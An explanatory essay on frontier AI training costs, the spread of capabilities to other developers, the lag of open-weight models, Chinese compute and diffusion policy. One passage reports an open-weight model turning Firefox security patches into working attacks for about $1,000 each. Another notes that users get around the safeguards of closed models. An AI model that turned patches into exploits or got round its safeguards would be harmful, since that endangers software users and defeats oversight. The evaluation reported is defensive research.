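Compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but they will probably stop lengthening soon. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months by 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

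Chip supply is another limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the industry because much of the world's computing capacity belongs to others. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. The industry already invests about $1 trillion a year in total.

These limits matter most for the $233 billion run. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's, they would reach that level in mid-2032, the same year as in Cottier's simple extrapolation and eight years before his best guess. But on the 2023 report's assumption that chips last two years, a 100-day run uses up about 14% of their value, so a $233 billion run would need around $1.7 trillion of hardware. In early 2026, all US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks came to 1.4% of GDP, according to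 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A run of that size in 2032 would require far more investment, which is a good reason to expect growth to slow before then, as Cottier did in 2023.

### Concentration among a few developers

Even if cost growth slows after 2027, frontier training would remain too expensive for most organisations. Cottier and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, since a small number of developers may find it easier to coordinate on responsible development. But the public would have little oversight of a powerful technology, and fewer perspectives would shape it, especially from universities. The paper does not test whether a small group would coordinate.

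Ownership of the hardware has become more concentrated since then. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

One objection is that the cost of a final run greatly understates the cost of reaching the frontier. A company with $500 million could perhaps pay for a run like Grok 4's, but not for the research that leads to a better model. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

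Acquisition cost, the paper's measure of the barrier to entry, partly addresses this objection, but companies can also rent hardware, as Anthropic does from Amazon. A company that follows the leaders can also skip some of their experiments, though Denain and Wu found only mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it skipped experiments, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax's $141 million a year is more than 40 times the €3 million grant for BLOOM, so cheaper imitation helps new companies much more than universities.

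## Measuring how fast capabilities reach other developers and users

An AI capability spreads when other developers learn to build similar models, when people obtain the weights of an existing model, or when using one becomes cheap. These happen at different speeds. Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, but outside researchers waited nearly two years before they could download one as good as GPT-3.

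### Building a model like GPT-3

Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities concern language models similar to GPT-3. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its weights for every word fragment and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Seven of his nine cases qualify. He considers four ways in which a model, dataset or method can spread:

- **Open publication.** The creators make it public or allow someone else to.
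- **Replication.** Another developer trains a model of identical design from scratch, and its benchmark scores come within 2% of the original's.
- **Incremental research.** A developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.
- **Multiple discovery.** Two groups reach the same idea or result independently.

He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

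DeepMind produced Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, in December 2020. Outsiders learned of it a year later, partly because DeepMind held back the paper for what Cottier estimates was about nine months longer than necessary. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Cottier thinks DeepMind was faster than Google because it was paying more attention to language models, and was already working on larger ones when GPT-3 appeared.

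Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried, but its largest model had only 20 billion weights.

Before OPT-175B, most developers with a GPT-3-like model had obtained it through incremental research, and none had made the weights widely available. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get access to OPT-175B, far more than had worked on building such models. Multiple discovery mattered little. Cottier thought that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to find the same results, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

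A model's capabilities can spread even if its weights stay secret, through what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. Other developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, each of which makes the secret model easier to reproduce. For example, OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, a program for training large models on thousands of chips. Meta then used Megatron-LM to train OPT-175B, and the BLOOM project also used it.

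### Why copying GPT-3 became cheaper

In 2022 Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. His estimate for Meta's OPT-175B was $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). With experiments and failed attempts included, his estimates were $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. OPT-175B cost less mainly because Meta used better chips. Its A100s could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s, and the two cost about the same to rent in 2022.

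The amortised costs in the 2024 paper are much lower than the 2022 estimates. The paper gives $700,000 for OPT-175B's final run. For GPT-3, it gives a hardware cost of $4 million for the whole development, which implies about $1.8 million for the final run if development took 2.2 times as much compute as that run. The 2022 estimates started from rental prices, which usually give about twice the amortised cost.

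For OPT-175B, that explains nearly all of the difference, since the later paper's cloud-price estimate is $1.5 million. It can't fully explain the difference for GPT-3, where the older figure is almost seven times the newer one. The rest probably comes from different assumptions about chip prices and utilisation. On the newer figures, copying GPT-3 cost a little over a third as much as the original run, compared with a seventh on the older ones.

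Better training methods reduced the cost further. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion fragments, which took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In March 2022, DeepMind published a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and training fragments. Cottier used it to calculate GPT-3's predicted error and find the model that would match it with the least compute. That model would have 15 billion weights, train on 1.17 trillion fragments, and need a third of GPT-3's compute. He estimated that training it would cost $290,000 on a developer's own hardware or $960,000 on rented chips.

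### What slowed and sped up other developers

Cottier's cost estimates fit his view that compute was a greater obstacle than expertise. For a typical GPT-3-like project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the text for GPT-3 cost only about $660,000. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built such a model alone in the two years after GPT-3.

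Money and expertise can partly replace each other. At Google Cloud's list price for A100s in 2022, GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $820,000 if the chips had run at full speed. Cottier's simple model then becomes:

total compute cost = $820,000 × (total compute ÷ final-run compute) × (price paid ÷ list price) ÷ utilisation

A top laboratory might spend about $1 million in total, using twice the compute of the final run, paying 30% of the list price by owning its chips and reaching 50% utilisation. A less experienced team might spend $8.6 million, using five times the compute of the final run, paying 63% of the list price and reaching 30% utilisation. Cottier thought that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could manage the $8.6 million project, and was 70% confident that this was roughly right.

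Publicity helped other developers most. Interest in GPT-3 rose sharply when people began posting demonstrations of it on Twitter, some time after the paper came out. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months. Sponsored compute was the second-biggest help. CoreWeave, a new cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, let EleutherAI use its chips for free, and French research agencies paid for BLOOM's compute. Open tools such as Megatron-LM were third.

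Cottier also forecast how many more developers would build GPT-3-like models. About ten had done so by August 2022. Given the lower cost, he expected about 100 more by August 2024 if expertise were no barrier, and about 20 after accounting for the expertise needed. The data behind Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag include at least ten newcomers that passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP between those dates: Alibaba, Anthropic, Baichuan, DeepSeek, Inflection AI, MosaicML, Mistral AI, 01.AI, xAI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's models use only part of their weights at a time, which puts them outside his definition. But many models are missing from the data, so the true number could plausibly be around 20.

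### How far open-weight models lag

For the November 2024 report on open models, Cottier and his colleagues compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They found that open models lagged about a year behind closed ones overall, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to TIME.

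Later estimates by Cottier's colleagues mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Published | What the comparison covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Several benchmarks | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | ECI, since January 2023 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
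| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

An 8-point gap is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The October 2025 average is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The estimates in the table come from different methods, so they do not show that the lag fell from a year to three months and then grew again. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score after a closed model had done so. For the May 2026 estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

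The measured lag of open models depends heavily on which closed model Llama 3.1 405B is judged to match. In the 2024 comparison, open models reached GPT-4's level of performance after 16 months, with the release of that model. On the ECI, though, Llama was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Closed models had improved little between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 128 and Claude 130, and Epoch AI counts scores as equal when the difference is within the margin of error. When the frontier moves slowly, a small difference in scores can change the measured lag by more than a year.

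The May 2026 estimate also favors open-weight models. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

Independent comparisons vary in the same way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the index of Artificial Analysis, another testing company, peaked at nearly 10 months around December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual programming tasks.

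Private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, usually show longer lags. By mid-2026, open-weight models were roughly 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Part of the difference may also arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and those providers' copies sometimes perform slightly worse.

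Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. The ECI excludes models without enough public test results, so the true lag is probably longer than four months.

### The price of use

A model's weights are of little use to someone who can't afford to run it, but running a model costs far less than training it. In 2022 Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million words a day for $240 of rented computing. Generating that much text with GPT-3 would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's paid service. Even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20% as much in compute as developing it, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%.

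In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell. For each score, they kept only the models that were cheaper than every earlier model at that level and fitted a trend to their prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million word fragments in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher and cost $0.12. GPT-4 had answered only 33% of the questions correctly, so its score was not a high standard to match.

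The fastest price drops all began after January 2024, and the researchers doubted they would last. They excluded reasoning models, which write much longer answers and so cost more than their price per word fragment suggests. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a cheap model is if its developer trained it with the test in mind. While a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer.

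People can also run capable models at home. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How followers stay close with less compute

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. The hardware gap is much larger. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

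The estimate relies on satellite images, which show, for example, coloured streaks on the cooling fans that indicate the fans were turning and the building was in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three working buildings in November 2026, with the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 5% of Colossus 2's 1.5 million, so the 7% figure probably includes a fourth building that Epoch AI expects to open in December. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so the site's computers use nearly a fifth as much power as Colossus 2's despite having a much smaller share of its capacity. In August 2024, the largest data center in the world had about the capacity listed for Horinger in late 2026, which makes the hardware lag about two years.

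Yet a site of this size can train a good model. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% utilisation and half their listed 8-bit speed, to allow for a more precise number format, the whole site could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about two days, and one the size of Grok 4's in six months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and the model's ECI score was close to that of GPT-5, released the previous August.

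The data behind Epoch AI's lag estimates show how much less compute some followers needed:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
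| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

Meta matched GPT-4 with more compute than OpenAI used. Five months later, DeepSeek did better with less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

Published methods account for part of the savings, as they did after GPT-3, and cheaper hardware lowers the cost of the compute still needed. A follower can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each of these causes saves. Figures for the final training run also exclude experiments, which use most of a developer's research computing.

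Horinger is also not a good measure of the computing power Chinese developers can use. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. They can rent Western chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's.

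Chinese developers may lose some of their access to American technology. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) attributes the small Chinese lag to smuggled NVIDIA chips, rented chips and distillation from American models, and reports that the US government and AI companies moved against all three in November 2026. If the lag now grows, that access was probably important, but if it stays the same, published methods and Chinese engineering explain more of why it is small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as NVIDIA, so Huawei alone could not soon replace the lost chips.

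### Limiting diffusion, or using the delay

In 2022 Cottier argued that governance should focus on compute, because he expected it to remain essential to progress and thought it easier to control than data or ideas. He also favoured acting when developers train a model, because far fewer organisations can train one than can run one.

According to Rethink Priorities, he also proposed that leading developers privately discuss the risks of publishing key methods, give vetted users controlled access to large datasets instead of releasing them, and spend more on security. He thought these measures were probably worthwhile but wanted further study before anyone adopted them.

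Later evidence supports a weaker version of the case for compute. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, which has far more computing capacity than China, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Limits on compute seem to delay followers but not stop them. Secrecy about methods has a similar weakness, because a diffusion cascade can continue as long as some capable developers still publish. Security is different because a thief who copies the weights needs neither the compute nor the expertise that went into them, so the weights become more valuable to steal as training costs rise.

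In cybersecurity, open models trail closed ones by about half a year, and the 2024 report suggests using that delay to test the closed models. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for such work, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before users receive the update, and the model turned those fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A software maker could have prepared by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but only if someone had tested a closed model months earlier and found that it could do this.

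Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that policy should depend on how the lag changes. If it widens, regulators can focus on closed models, since dangers will appear there first. If it narrows, they have to consider whether to regulate open models, which no single company controls.

Seger also sees large benefits in openness, which brings more people from more countries into AI development. She said that AI in India's public services runs almost entirely on open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that society needs open versions of any model it depends on, so that outsiders can find the source of problems. Critics could examine the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, for bias and copyright infringement, which they could not do with OpenAI's DALL-E. Closed models are not fully secure either, because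 users often find ways around their safeguards.

Many of these benefits do not require the newest model. A researcher can study a year-old model, and a public agency can adapt one. This is a reason to delay the release of the most dangerous capabilities rather than end open release altogether. But a delay would hurt a company that uses open weights to compete with the leaders, and it would work only if developers in both the United States and China followed it.
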